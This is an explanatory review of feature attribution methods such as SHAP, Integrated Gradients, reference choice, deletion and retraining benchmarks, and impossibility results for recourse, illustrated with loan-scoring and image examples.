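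### What the axioms leave open

These uniqueness theorems apply only after someone has chosen the reference and decided what it means for a feature to be absent. In the loan example, changing the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0) makes both attributions zero under either method, because the reference then also scores 1. The next section considers how to choose a reference.

How a method removes a feature matters as much as how it shares out the credit. It can replace the feature with a fixed value, with values drawn from the training data, or with values drawn only from cases that share the remaining features. It can also retrain the model without the feature. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and Lundberg (2020) classify methods by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence. The table in *Feature Removal Is a Unifying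 Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists many methods that use the Shapley formula but remove features in different ways.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the third of these rules, although their estimation methods often simplify it by assuming that the features are independent. Under this rule, v(S) is the model's average output over cases that match the input on the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that this rule can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes using only three of ten features. The other seven still received non-zero attributions, because fixing the value of one changes which patients are averaged, and those patients also differ in the features that the model uses. With a fixed reference, the seven features got zero. The Shapley formula satisfies the dummy axiom in both calculations,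 but under SHAP's rule the axiom applies to the averages v(S), not to the model.

### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how far six methods disagree on real data. The methods were plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP. The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the sizes of the scores were not comparable between methods, so the researchers compared the features' rankings and signs.

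They used records of criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset) and loan applicants (German Credit), news articles (AG News), and photographs. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order, near 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order reverses the other.

| Model | Features ranked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on COMPAS | 7 facts about a defendant | Negative for multiple defendants in 10 of the 15 pairs of methods |
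| Text classifier on AG News | Words | 0.4–0.6 between LIME and other methods; 0.2–0.4 between Kernel SHAP and other methods |
| Image classifier | Regions of a photograph | 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP |
| Image classifier | Pixels | 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad |

The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS. Both image results come from the same classifier, so the units that a method ranks may affect agreement as much as the model does.

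Some of this disagreement is expected from the methods' definitions. On COMPAS, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad give rates of change, while the other two multiply rates by how far a feature lies from its reference. A feature with a steep slope that lies close to its reference will therefore rank high with the first pair and low with the second, and neither ranking is a mistake.

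Interactions between features also cause disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues give the example of the model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, in which x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Measured alone, x₁ has an average effect of zero, because its effect is 3x₁ in half the cases and −3x₁ in the other half, but measured with the other features present, it has an effect of 3x₁x₂. Their method divides the data into regions, here by the value of x₂, and the two measurements agree within each region.

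Practitioners rarely resolve disagreements in this way. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two used a measure of how faithfully an explanation matches the model. The first two groups, 12 people in total, make up the 86% that the paper describes as lacking a principled approach.

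Two later studies, neither of which repeated the original experiment, found closer agreement between related methods. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) applied DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP (which combines gradients with random perturbations) to a model that detects brief arousals during sleep. The two methods ranked the input channels very similarly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method on 116 features extracted from a network's activations, and found rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80.

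*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree on them more often. This would spare users a confusing choice, but two methods can agree and both leave out something important. For example, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give each feature 1/2 for all three scores in this section's first table, although income is replaceable in one, indispensable in another and independent of savings in the third. Across eight datasets and six families of model, Oh found that 45–57% of pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels for how they acted.

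## Which reference value should stand for an absent feature?

Attribution methods divide the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features, so the attributions depend on the reference x′. Take the score x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. With the reference (1, 0), the score still rises from 0 to 1, but x₁ is the same in the reference and the input, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. The attributions (1/2, 1/2) explain why the score is higher than when both features are absent, while (0, 1) explains why it is higher than when only x₂ is absent.

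Some references can lead a method to give every feature 0. In the loan example, the score is min(a + b, 1) and the applicant is at (1, 1). The reference (0.5, 0.5) also scores 1, as does every mixture of the two cases, so the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both give each feature 0. This is correct if the question is what the applicant gained by having twice the reference income and savings, but an applicant who did not know the reference might wrongly conclude that the model ignores both features.

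### Candidate references

The most common reference is zero, which for a photograph usually means a black image. Zero works well when it means absence, as in a count of how often a word appears. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out that a blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, so it is a poor stand-in for a missing measurement in a model of medical risk. If a patient's record did show 0, Integrated Gradients would multiply the gradients by 0 − 0 and give blood sugar no credit for the prediction of high risk.

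Integrated Gradients always assigns zero to pixels that match the reference. With a black reference, black pixels therefore get zero, as they do with gradient times input, and the map for a photograph of a killer whale did not highlight the black parts of the whale. A reference of another colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. Sturmfels and colleagues tried to avoid this by moving every pixel as far from its actual value as the valid range allows. But this turns dark pixels white and light pixels black, so the reference becomes a kind of negative of the photograph and still contains a lot of information about the image.

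Using the mean of the training data compares an applicant with an average case, so the applicant's income gets credit only for differing from the average income. However, the mean may not resemble any real case, and its score can differ from the average score. Suppose half of a bank's past applicants had (0, 0) and the other half had (1, 1). Their mean, (0.5, 0.5), scores 1 even though half of them scored 0, so the applicant's features get no credit.

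A blurred copy of the photograph keeps the broad shapes but removes the detail, so attributions measured against it show which details raised the score. Pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change when the image is blurred, so they get little credit even if the network relies on a large patch of uniform colour. Blurring suits only images, so other kinds of data need other references. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions a paraphrase as a possible reference for a sentence.

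Another option is to use visual noise as the reference, giving every pixel a random value, with all values equally likely. Some of these values will be close to the real ones, and those pixels will get almost no credit, which leaves speckles on the map. Averaging the attributions over many random references removes the speckles. But random pixels are independent of their neighbours, unlike those in any photograph, and a network may treat noise as informative.

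A named comparison case is often the clearest reference. An applicant who asks why the bank approved someone else's loan has already chosen that person as the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference that matches a refused applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that only features within the applicant's control get credit. Age then gets zero credit because it is the same in both cases, which does not show that the model ignores age. They also admit that someone has to choose the case, and that sometimes there is no obvious choice.

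When there is no obvious case, a researcher can use many training cases as references and average the results. Expected Gradients does this for Integrated Gradients. It repeatedly draws a training case x′ and a random fraction α between 0 and 1, and averages

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)).

The averaged attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the training data. For the bank whose past applicants had (0, 0) or (1, 1), the reference (0, 0) gives the applicant's features 1/2 each, and the reference (1, 1) gives them 0. The average is 1/4 each, and the total of 1/2 equals the applicant's score of 1 minus the average score of 1/2. These attributions differ from those obtained by using the average applicant as the reference.

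However, this approach needs more samples than a single reference does before the total stabilizes. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that Expected Gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background in photographs. The result also depends on whose records go into the average. If the bank had kept only the records of applicants with a full score, every reference would score 1, and the applicant's income and savings would again get zero attribution.

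### Correlated features

The average output v(S) in the Shapley formula depends on how a method fills in the features outside S. Marginal replacement takes their values from any training case, while conditional replacement takes them only from cases that match the input on the features in S. SHAP's definition uses conditional replacement. The two methods give the same result when the features are independent, which is rarely true of real data.

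*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a simple model. In loan terms, suppose the score equals income and ignores savings. Half of past applicants have income and savings both equal to 0, and the other half have both equal to 1, as does the new applicant.

| Replacement | v(neither known) | v(income known) | v(savings known) | v(both known) | Credit to income | Credit to savings |
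|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under conditional replacement, savings gets half the credit although the model never uses it, because a savings value of 1 implies an income of 1. Marginal replacement avoids this, but it runs the model on an applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 0, a combination that never occurs in the data. This is harmless here because the score doesn't depend on savings, but a neural network's output on such an input may depend on arbitrary details of its training.

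Sundararajan and Najmi argue against conditional replacement. Suppose a bank complies with a regulator's ban on using a certain feature. The feature could still receive a large attribution, and the regulator might wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Their example for monotonicity is a model that computes 100x + y, with training data containing three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Conditional replacement gives y an attribution of about 16.1 for the input (1, 0) but about −7.9 for (1, 1), although raising y from 0 to 1 raised the output. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, which makes the output high.

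Conditional replacement also needs enough matching cases. If nobody else shares any of a patient's exact measurements, such as age or blood pressure, fixing any one feature leaves only that patient. Whichever feature is fixed first then gets the whole difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. Since each feature comes first equally often, they all get equal attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to their diabetes data would produce this result for every patient. Counting patients with similar values as matches helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi got different attributions from the two definitions of "similar" they tried.

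Janzing and colleagues make a causal argument for marginal replacement, based on the difference between an applicant's real income and the income entered into the program. Real income and real savings may have common causes, but the bank could enter any combination of numbers. To find out how the income entry affects the output, one sets that entry and lets the others vary as they normally would, which is an intervention in Woodward's sense. They therefore consider marginal replacement the right quantity, not just a convenient approximation to conditional replacement. They wanted to stop others from "improving" the SHAP software by making it approximate conditional replacement more accurately.

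Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, tried to make that improvement. They took v(S) to be the best guess at the model's output by someone who knows only the features in S. The conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error, and ignoring the dependence between known and unknown features would make the guess worse. They estimated the conditional distribution in several ways. One method fits a multivariate normal distribution to the data, another keeps each feature's observed distribution and uses a normal model only for the dependence between features, and a third gives more weight to training cases that resemble the input. They also combined these methods, because the weighting worked well only when few features were known.

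Both teams found their own method more accurate, but they defined the true answer differently. Aas and colleagues defined it by conditional replacement. In their simulations with a linear model and three features, standard Kernel SHAP did worse than all of their new estimates once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues defined the true answer as each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is what marginal replacement gives for a linear model. They fitted linear models to smartphone sensor data 1,000 times and found smaller errors with marginal replacement. The experiments therefore show how well each procedure estimates its own target, but they cannot show which target is right.

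Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They used data from 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from four features, including age and waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). Conditional replacement still gave credit to BMI, which is correlated with the features the model used. Sundararajan and Najmi regard such credit as misleading, but Chen and colleagues argue that it can help to detect when a model that leaves out a sensitive feature relies on others that stand in for it. They add that simpler checks, such as looking at the correlations directly, can also detect this.

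They tested the two purposes separately. For the first, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers on a lending site would default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, set up to ten of them to their averages in that order, and recorded the predicted risk after each change. The risk fell much further with the ranking from marginal replacement. The test nearly guarantees this result, because in a linear model a feature's marginal attribution is exactly how much the score changes when the feature moves to its average. The test is still relevant to an applicant who wants to know which entries on the form lowered the score.

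For the second purpose, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group, then used attributions to look for the 40. Conditional replacement found more of them because it also gave some of the attribution to correlated genes that the model had not used. A different kind of linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated features during training, worked about as well with marginal replacement. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

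These results favour marginal replacement for explaining a model's output, if the model behaves sensibly on the unusual combinations of feature values that replacement creates. Conditional replacement describes the data as well as the model. This makes it useful for learning about genes or finding stand-ins for a sensitive feature, but its results should not be taken as a list of the features the model uses.

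### Testing a reference by deleting pixels

People cannot judge a reference value just by looking at the maps it produces. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encoded the correct digit. The network was more than 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner. Expected Gradients correctly highlighted the corner, but a simple edge detector produced a more plausible map by outlining the digit.

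A deletion test is meant to replace this kind of judgement with a measurement. It removes the pixels with the highest attributions and records how fast the score falls. Sturmfels and colleagues did this for 1,000 correctly classified photographs, replacing pixels with either the mean or blurred values. References drawn from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred reference also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The deletion test also needs a reference, so it may favour attribution methods that use a similar one.

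*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using the same network throughout, and found that the ranking depended heavily on the reference value used to delete features. It also proved that, with a linear model, whose output is a sum of terms wᵢxᵢ, a researcher could make either of two groups of methods win by choosing how to delete features. If deletion sets a feature to zero, the output changes by wᵢxᵢ, so gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion give the best deletion order. If deletion instead adds random noise to the feature, the average change depends only on wᵢ, so plain gradients and SmoothGrad give the best order.

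The ranking was more stable in the reverse test, called insertion, which starts with an image made entirely of reference values and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. Picard and colleagues found that the ranking was more stable because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training distribution. This is worrying because methods then score well mostly by quickly making the image look normal again. In the deletion test, 80% of the score came from images still close to the distribution.

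They proposed that a reference should remove the information in the pixels it replaces and keep the image close to those the network was trained on. They measured the first by how far the network's raw scores fell and the second by how close the altered image's activations were to those of known images. None of the existing references they tested met both requirements, and those that removed more information generally produced images less like the training images. Filling in the gaps with an image-generating model did not solve the problem either. When they gave the network images made only of reference values, it confidently predicted a class for most references, as if those values were evidence for that class.

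### Removing pixels and retraining

Accuracy can fall after deletion because the deleted pixels mattered, or only because the network has never seen images with holes in them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") to separate these explanations. ROAR computes attributions for every image in the training and test sets, replaces a chosen share of the highest-scoring pixels with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The new network learns that the mean colour carries no information. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the removed pixels probably contained information that the remaining pixels do not.

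In the first experiment, removing 90% of pixels at random from ImageNet photographs reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar appearance of the images rather than from lost information.

Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features without retraining the model, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy held steady until they had removed all 12.

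In ROAR tests on three large image collections, three well-known methods (plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients) did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Averaging the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image did much better than random, as did taking the variance of the gradients over those copies. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did worse than a single gradient map. The test takes a lot of computation, since 18 methods, five levels of removal and five training runs for each required 450 networks per image collection.

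ROAR also tests a retrained network rather than the one that the attributions describe. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only one of two highly correlated features, and an attribution method that correctly gives that feature all the credit. After that feature is removed, a retrained model can use the other and perform almost as well, so ROAR gives the correct method a poor result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are removed, so they test several levels of removal.

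Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a different weakness. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the map itself. Yet blurring the maps before running ROAR improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections. Replacing each value in the map with the largest value nearby improved it in 74. In ROAD, a later variant of the test designed to reduce such distortions, the figures were 78 and 76.

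The shape of the removed area explains much of this. Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random from a collection of bird photographs. When they removed scattered pixels, the retrained network was 71% accurate, because the neighbouring pixels still showed most of the bird. When they removed a single rectangle of the same area, it was 28% accurate. Blurred maps tend to select solid patches, so they benefit from the same effect.

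They also proved that a map can do better in ROAR after losing all its information about the model. Suppose each input records two coin tosses and the correct label is the first toss. An attribution map highlights the first toss for some models and the second for others. A map that always highlights the first toss would carry no information about which toss a given model relies on, but it would score better in ROAR, because removing the first toss always removes the information needed to predict the label. A good ROAR result is therefore weak evidence that an attribution map describes the model, especially when the competing maps differ in how blurred they are.

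### Letting the model define absence

Picard and colleagues built a reference by searching for an image that brings the activations in the layer just before the network's output as close to zero as possible. In principle, such an image contains nothing that the network recognises, even if it does not look blank to a person. The reference depends on the network but not on the photograph being explained. It balanced removing information and keeping the image familiar better than the other references they tested.

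*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) goes further and defines the reference by the model's output. The reference is the maximum-entropy prediction, which gives each of the C classes the same probability, 1/C. Nobody has to choose a colour or a reference image, but the method has to find how to change the photograph so that the network produces this prediction.

FRInGe first draws a path from the network's actual prediction p to the uniform prediction q. It measures the distance between them with the Fisher–Rao distance,

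d(p, q) = 2 arccos(√(p₁q₁) + … + √(p_C q_C)),

and follows the shortest path under this measure. It then alters the photograph in small steps so that the network's predictions stay close to the path. At each step, it multiplies the change in every pixel by the gradient there, as Integrated Gradients does along a straight line. The sum gives the attributions, which account for the difference in score between the photograph and the last image reached.

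Martino and Tschiatschek tested FRInGe on ImageNet photographs with six networks and compared it with ten other methods. FRInGe did best on a version of the insertion test that also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in the network's confidence. On this test, it had the highest average score for five of the six networks. On ResNet-18, for example, it scored 0.597, against 0.577 for BlurIG and 0.443 for Integrated Gradients, although its margin of error overlapped with BlurIG's.

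BlurIG did best on ordinary insertion and deletion, which depend only on how the pixels are ranked. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.563 for insertion, against 0.492 for FRInGe. BlurIG follows a path of increasingly blurred images, and the tests also removed pixels by blurring, so its advantage may again come from resembling the test. When the researchers changed the photographs slightly to test stability, FRInGe's attributions changed less than those of Integrated Gradients on two networks and more on the other four.

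FRInGe still requires choices. Its path depends on settings that limit the size of each step and keep the changes smooth. The last image on the path may not produce the uniform prediction that the method aims for, in which case the attributions describe a somewhat different comparison. Using a uniform prediction to represent ignorance is also a choice. If a bank approves 80% of applications, someone who knows nothing about an applicant should expect an 80% chance of approval, not 50%. Martino and Tschiatschek accept that other reference predictions may suit other problems, and suggest that a reference could favour a particular class when someone wants to know why the model did not choose it.

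*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use one. It recommends that researchers report their assumptions along with the attribution scores. These include the reference, how they defined a feature's absence and, where relevant, the path between the reference and the input. For the loan applicant, researchers would report the reference (0, 0) along with the credit of 1/2 for income, so readers could judge whether an applicant with no income and no savings was a sensible comparison.

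## Do attribution scores predict what a nearby change would do?

With the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give 1/2 to the income of the loan applicant at (1, 1). Lowering that income slightly would leave the score at 1, although an applicant who sees the 1/2 might expect the score to fall. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of models such as neural networks, no complete and linear attribution method can guarantee better answers than random guessing about how a model behaves near the input.

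### Attributions as evidence in a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of an attribution as someone running a statistical test between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour in some neighbourhood of the input. The null hypothesis might be that changing income by up to 0.2 leaves the score unchanged, and the alternative might be that more income raises it. The reader sees the attributions φ but cannot run the model, and applies a rule such as "reject the null hypothesis if income's attribution is above 0.1". The rule may involve chance, so let h(φ) be the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis given φ.

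Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(φ) over all models for which the null hypothesis is true,

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(φ) over all models for which the alternative is true.

A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A reader who ignores the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear method does better:

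specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The result applies to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where someone wants to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the model's output. The other is checking for spurious features, to see whether the model reacts at all to something that should be irrelevant, such as a hospital's logo on an X-ray.

### Why the same attributions fit opposite behaviour

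Three loan scores illustrate the problem. Each depends only on a + b, where a is income and b is savings, and each is 0 at the reference (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1). Income and savings are interchangeable in all three, so Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give them equal attributions (symmetry). The attributions must sum to the change in score, which is 1 (completeness), so each feature gets 1/2.

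| Score | Attribution to income | Effect of 0.2 less income | Effect of 0.2 more income |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(a + b, 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (a + b)/2 | 1/2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| min(a + b, 3 − a − b) | 1/2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

An applicant who knows only the attributions cannot tell whether a pay rise would help, do nothing or do harm.

The proof constructs such cases by keeping the model fixed near the input and changing it farther away. Suppose a score g depends only on income, with the input at 1, the reference at 0 and a neighbourhood from 0.8 to 1.2. By completeness, income's attribution is g(1) − g(0). If g equals 1 throughout the neighbourhood, income's attribution can be any chosen value c, with g(0) set to 1 − c and a straight line joining it to the flat part between 0 and 0.8. A second score that rises steeply through the neighbourhood but also equals 1 at the input gives income the same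 attribution if its value at 0 is 1 − c.

Any rule that uses only c must treat the two scores alike. If it rejects "flat" with probability p, it is right about the first score with probability 1 − p and about the second with probability p. These two probabilities always add up to 1.

Linearity extends the argument to many features. If a score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method can handle each function separately, so altering the income function changes income's attribution but not the others. The construction also needs a reference that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood, and a class of models flexible enough to contain both the original and the altered version. Neural networks are easily flexible enough, but a bank's models would not be if they were all weighted sums of features, because their slopes cannot change between 0 and 0.8.

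### What the gradient guarantees

The theorem does not cover the gradient, because the gradient is not complete. However, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly predicts what the model will do if the change is small enough. This follows from the definition of a rate of change, because an output that rises with income at a non-zero rate at x must keep rising over some distance from x.

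How far depends on how quickly the rate can change. Suppose the rate for income is g > 0 and changes by at most β for each unit of income. After an increase of t, the rate is still at least g − βt. Adding up these rates over an increase of d shows that the output rises by at least

gd − βd²/2,

which is positive whenever d is less than 2g/β. With a rate of 0.5 and β = 2, for example, any increase below 0.5 units raises the score.

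Shrinking the neighbourhood does not help Integrated Gradients or SHAP in the same way, because the construction changes the model only outside the neighbourhood and so works however small the neighbourhood is.

The distance over which the gradient's guarantee holds differs from model to model, and a reader who sees only the gradient can't work it out without knowing β. In networks built from units like max(0, ·), the gradient can jump, so there may be no finite β, although the gradient remains exact up to the nearest jump. A gradient of zero also doesn't mean that a change will have no effect. For example, the function x² has a gradient of zero at x = 0, but any change in x raises the output.

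For the loan applicant at (1, 1), the gradient happens to stay at zero over a long distance, because the score drops only if income and savings fall by more than 1 in total. The gradient therefore correctly predicts that a small cut in income would not change the score, whereas the attribution of 1/2 could mislead someone considering such a cut.

### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on trained neural networks, because a worst-case theorem shows only that misleading models exist, and ordinary training might never produce them. They tested inferences about recourse and spurious features, which they could check by changing the input and running the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did about as well as random guessing on these networks too.

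### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler approach, which is to state exactly what you want to know and then evaluate the model on a series of nearby inputs. To find out whether a pay rise of up to 0.2 would help the loan applicant, the bank can run the model on ten copies of the application, with incomes of 1.02, 1.04 and so on up to 1.20. This gives the score at those ten incomes. If the score can change by at most 1 per unit of income, the score at any income in between is within 0.01 of the score at the nearest tested income.

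This works well for a single feature. Answering a question about all features together takes far more computation, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a model has ten features and the behaviour of interest occurs only when every feature lies in a particular half of its range. A random input then has a 1 in 1,024 chance (1/2¹⁰) of producing the behaviour, and it takes about 3,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of finding it. With 20 features, the same chance requires about three million inputs.

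How much computation 3,000 evaluations take depends on the model. A credit-scoring model can process that many applications quickly, but a large language model needs much more computation for that many prompts. An image model would also need more evaluations, because a photograph has far more than ten pixels. Direct querying also requires access to the model, which the bank has but the applicant usually does not. The theorem therefore applies to an applicant who receives only a list of attributions.

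### How much does the worst case matter?

The theorem assumes that the reader knows almost nothing about the model beyond its attributions. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied a reader who knows more and starts with a class of models they consider possible. Learning the prediction at x rules out models that give a different prediction there, and learning the explanation rules out models that would have a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set of models is less complex than the set left after learning the prediction alone. The researchers measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is how well the models in a set can fit labels assigned by coin tosses.

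If the reader knows that the model is a weighted sum plus a constant, the prediction and the gradient together identify it completely. If the model may also have tiny, steep wiggles that keep it close to a straight line, the gradient at x may reflect only a wiggle, and Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative. It is also uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. The gradient becomes informative once the reader knows that the rates are bounded and cannot change too quickly, much like the β in the calculation above.

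SHAP is no more informative without such knowledge, although it uses the model's behaviour over a much larger region. With marginal replacement, the SHAP values at x depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, can divide the inputs into regions small enough to contain none of those inputs. SHAP values are therefore uninformative if the tree may be arbitrarily deep, but informative if the reader knows that its depth is limited, provided that the complexity measure uses enough data points.

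The standard for an "informative" explanation is demanding here, and a correct explanation can fail to meet it. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is uninformative even for sums of separate deep trees, one for each feature. In such a model, each SHAP value correctly gives the difference between that feature's contribution and its average contribution, but it places no useful limit on what the model does for other applicants. Similarly, the gradient can be exactly right about a tiny neighbourhood and still be uninformative, because almost none of the data lie there. The two sets of results are compatible because Bilodeau and colleagues let the neighbourhood shrink until the gradient is right, while Günther and colleagues ask what the gradient reveals about the model as a whole.

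Their results also suggest that a developer could add guarantees about the model to an explanation. A bank might publish a limit on how fast its model's rates can change, or certify that the gradient stays nearly the same for all applicants within a given distance. The second option makes gradients informative even for a large class of models, as long as the rates are bounded. Günther and colleagues doubt that such explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, without additions like these.

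### Attributions for other purposes

Defenders of Integrated Gradients and SHAP can reply that these methods were designed to divide the difference between two outputs among the features, not to predict the effect of a small change. All three scores in the table above do differ from their reference by 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the same distinction. It defines attribution as splitting one prediction into contributions from the features, and separates this from asking how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. It warns that confusing the two is a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

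This reply is mathematically correct, but users still need to know what the numbers are good for. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to summary statistics. An average is useful because people know which questions it answers, and nobody expects it to show whether a distribution is lopsided. The paper's examples of common misreadings include the beliefs that a feature with zero attribution is irrelevant to the prediction and that a p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

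A nearest counterfactual shows what would have to change for the decision to be different, which anyone can understand. Bordt and colleagues do not think that most attribution methods have an equally clear meaning. These methods are all supposed to show which features are important, yet their results differ so much that they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Integrated Gradients does have a precise meaning. It measures how much each feature's movement away from the reference contributes to the change in output. A researcher comparing a photograph with a black image may want to know this, but a refused applicant rarely does.

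Explanations based on attribution scores can omit how an applicant would need to change a feature to get credit. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examined explanations that highlighted the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores in a credit model built from many decision trees. SHAP highlighted credit utilisation, the share of available credit in use, in 32.3% of explanations. But 9% of individuals could get approval through this feature only by changing it by specific amounts, which the explanations did not include. Monthly income appeared in 48.1% of SHAP explanations, with no indication of whether it should go up or down. The paper proposes scoring each feature by how readily changing it would lead to approval, which directly measures what the applicant wants to know.

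### Recourse and robustness

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to attribution methods that lack completeness, so one could design such a method specifically for recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that a method that provides recourse cannot also be robust. Their result applies to every way of assigning numbers to features, including methods that use complete information about the model.

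An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a good enough outcome is within a person's reach, changing the features in the direction given by the attributions can achieve one. The person may go any distance in that direction, up to some limit. A method is robust if a small change in the input never makes the attributions change abruptly. Robustness seems reasonable because two nearly identical applicants would expect similar advice. But a theorem shows that for any sensible measure of what the person wants, there is a continuous model for which no method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

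The function x² shows how a continuous attribution can fail to indicate which way to move. Suppose someone at x wants to raise x² by at least 1 and can move at most 2 units. Moving left by 2 changes the value by (x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x, which is at least 1 when x ≤ 0.75. Similarly, moving right by 2 works when x ≥ −0.75. People below −0.75 can succeed only by moving left, so they need a negative attribution, and people above 0.75 need a positive one. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. At that point it gives no direction, even though moving 2 units either way would succeed.

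Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a website that checks profile pictures. Their model squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and rejects a picture if the result is too small. For one rejected picture, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel a score of zero. One version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive score, and SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative one. The user could have fixed the picture by darkening the background, but none of these scores pointed to that change. Brightening or darkening the whole picture evenly, as the LIME and SHAP scores might suggest, leaves the contrast unchanged.

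The same conflict arises in lending. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income or savings reaches 1, and applicants can move a straight-line distance of at most 0.6. For an applicant at (0.51, 0.50), the smallest change that gains approval is raising income by 0.49, while one at (0.50, 0.51) should raise savings by 0.49. The two applicants get completely different advice although their applications are almost the same. Telling both to raise income and savings equally would remove this jump in the advice, but they could reach only about (0.93, 0.93), and the bank would still refuse them.

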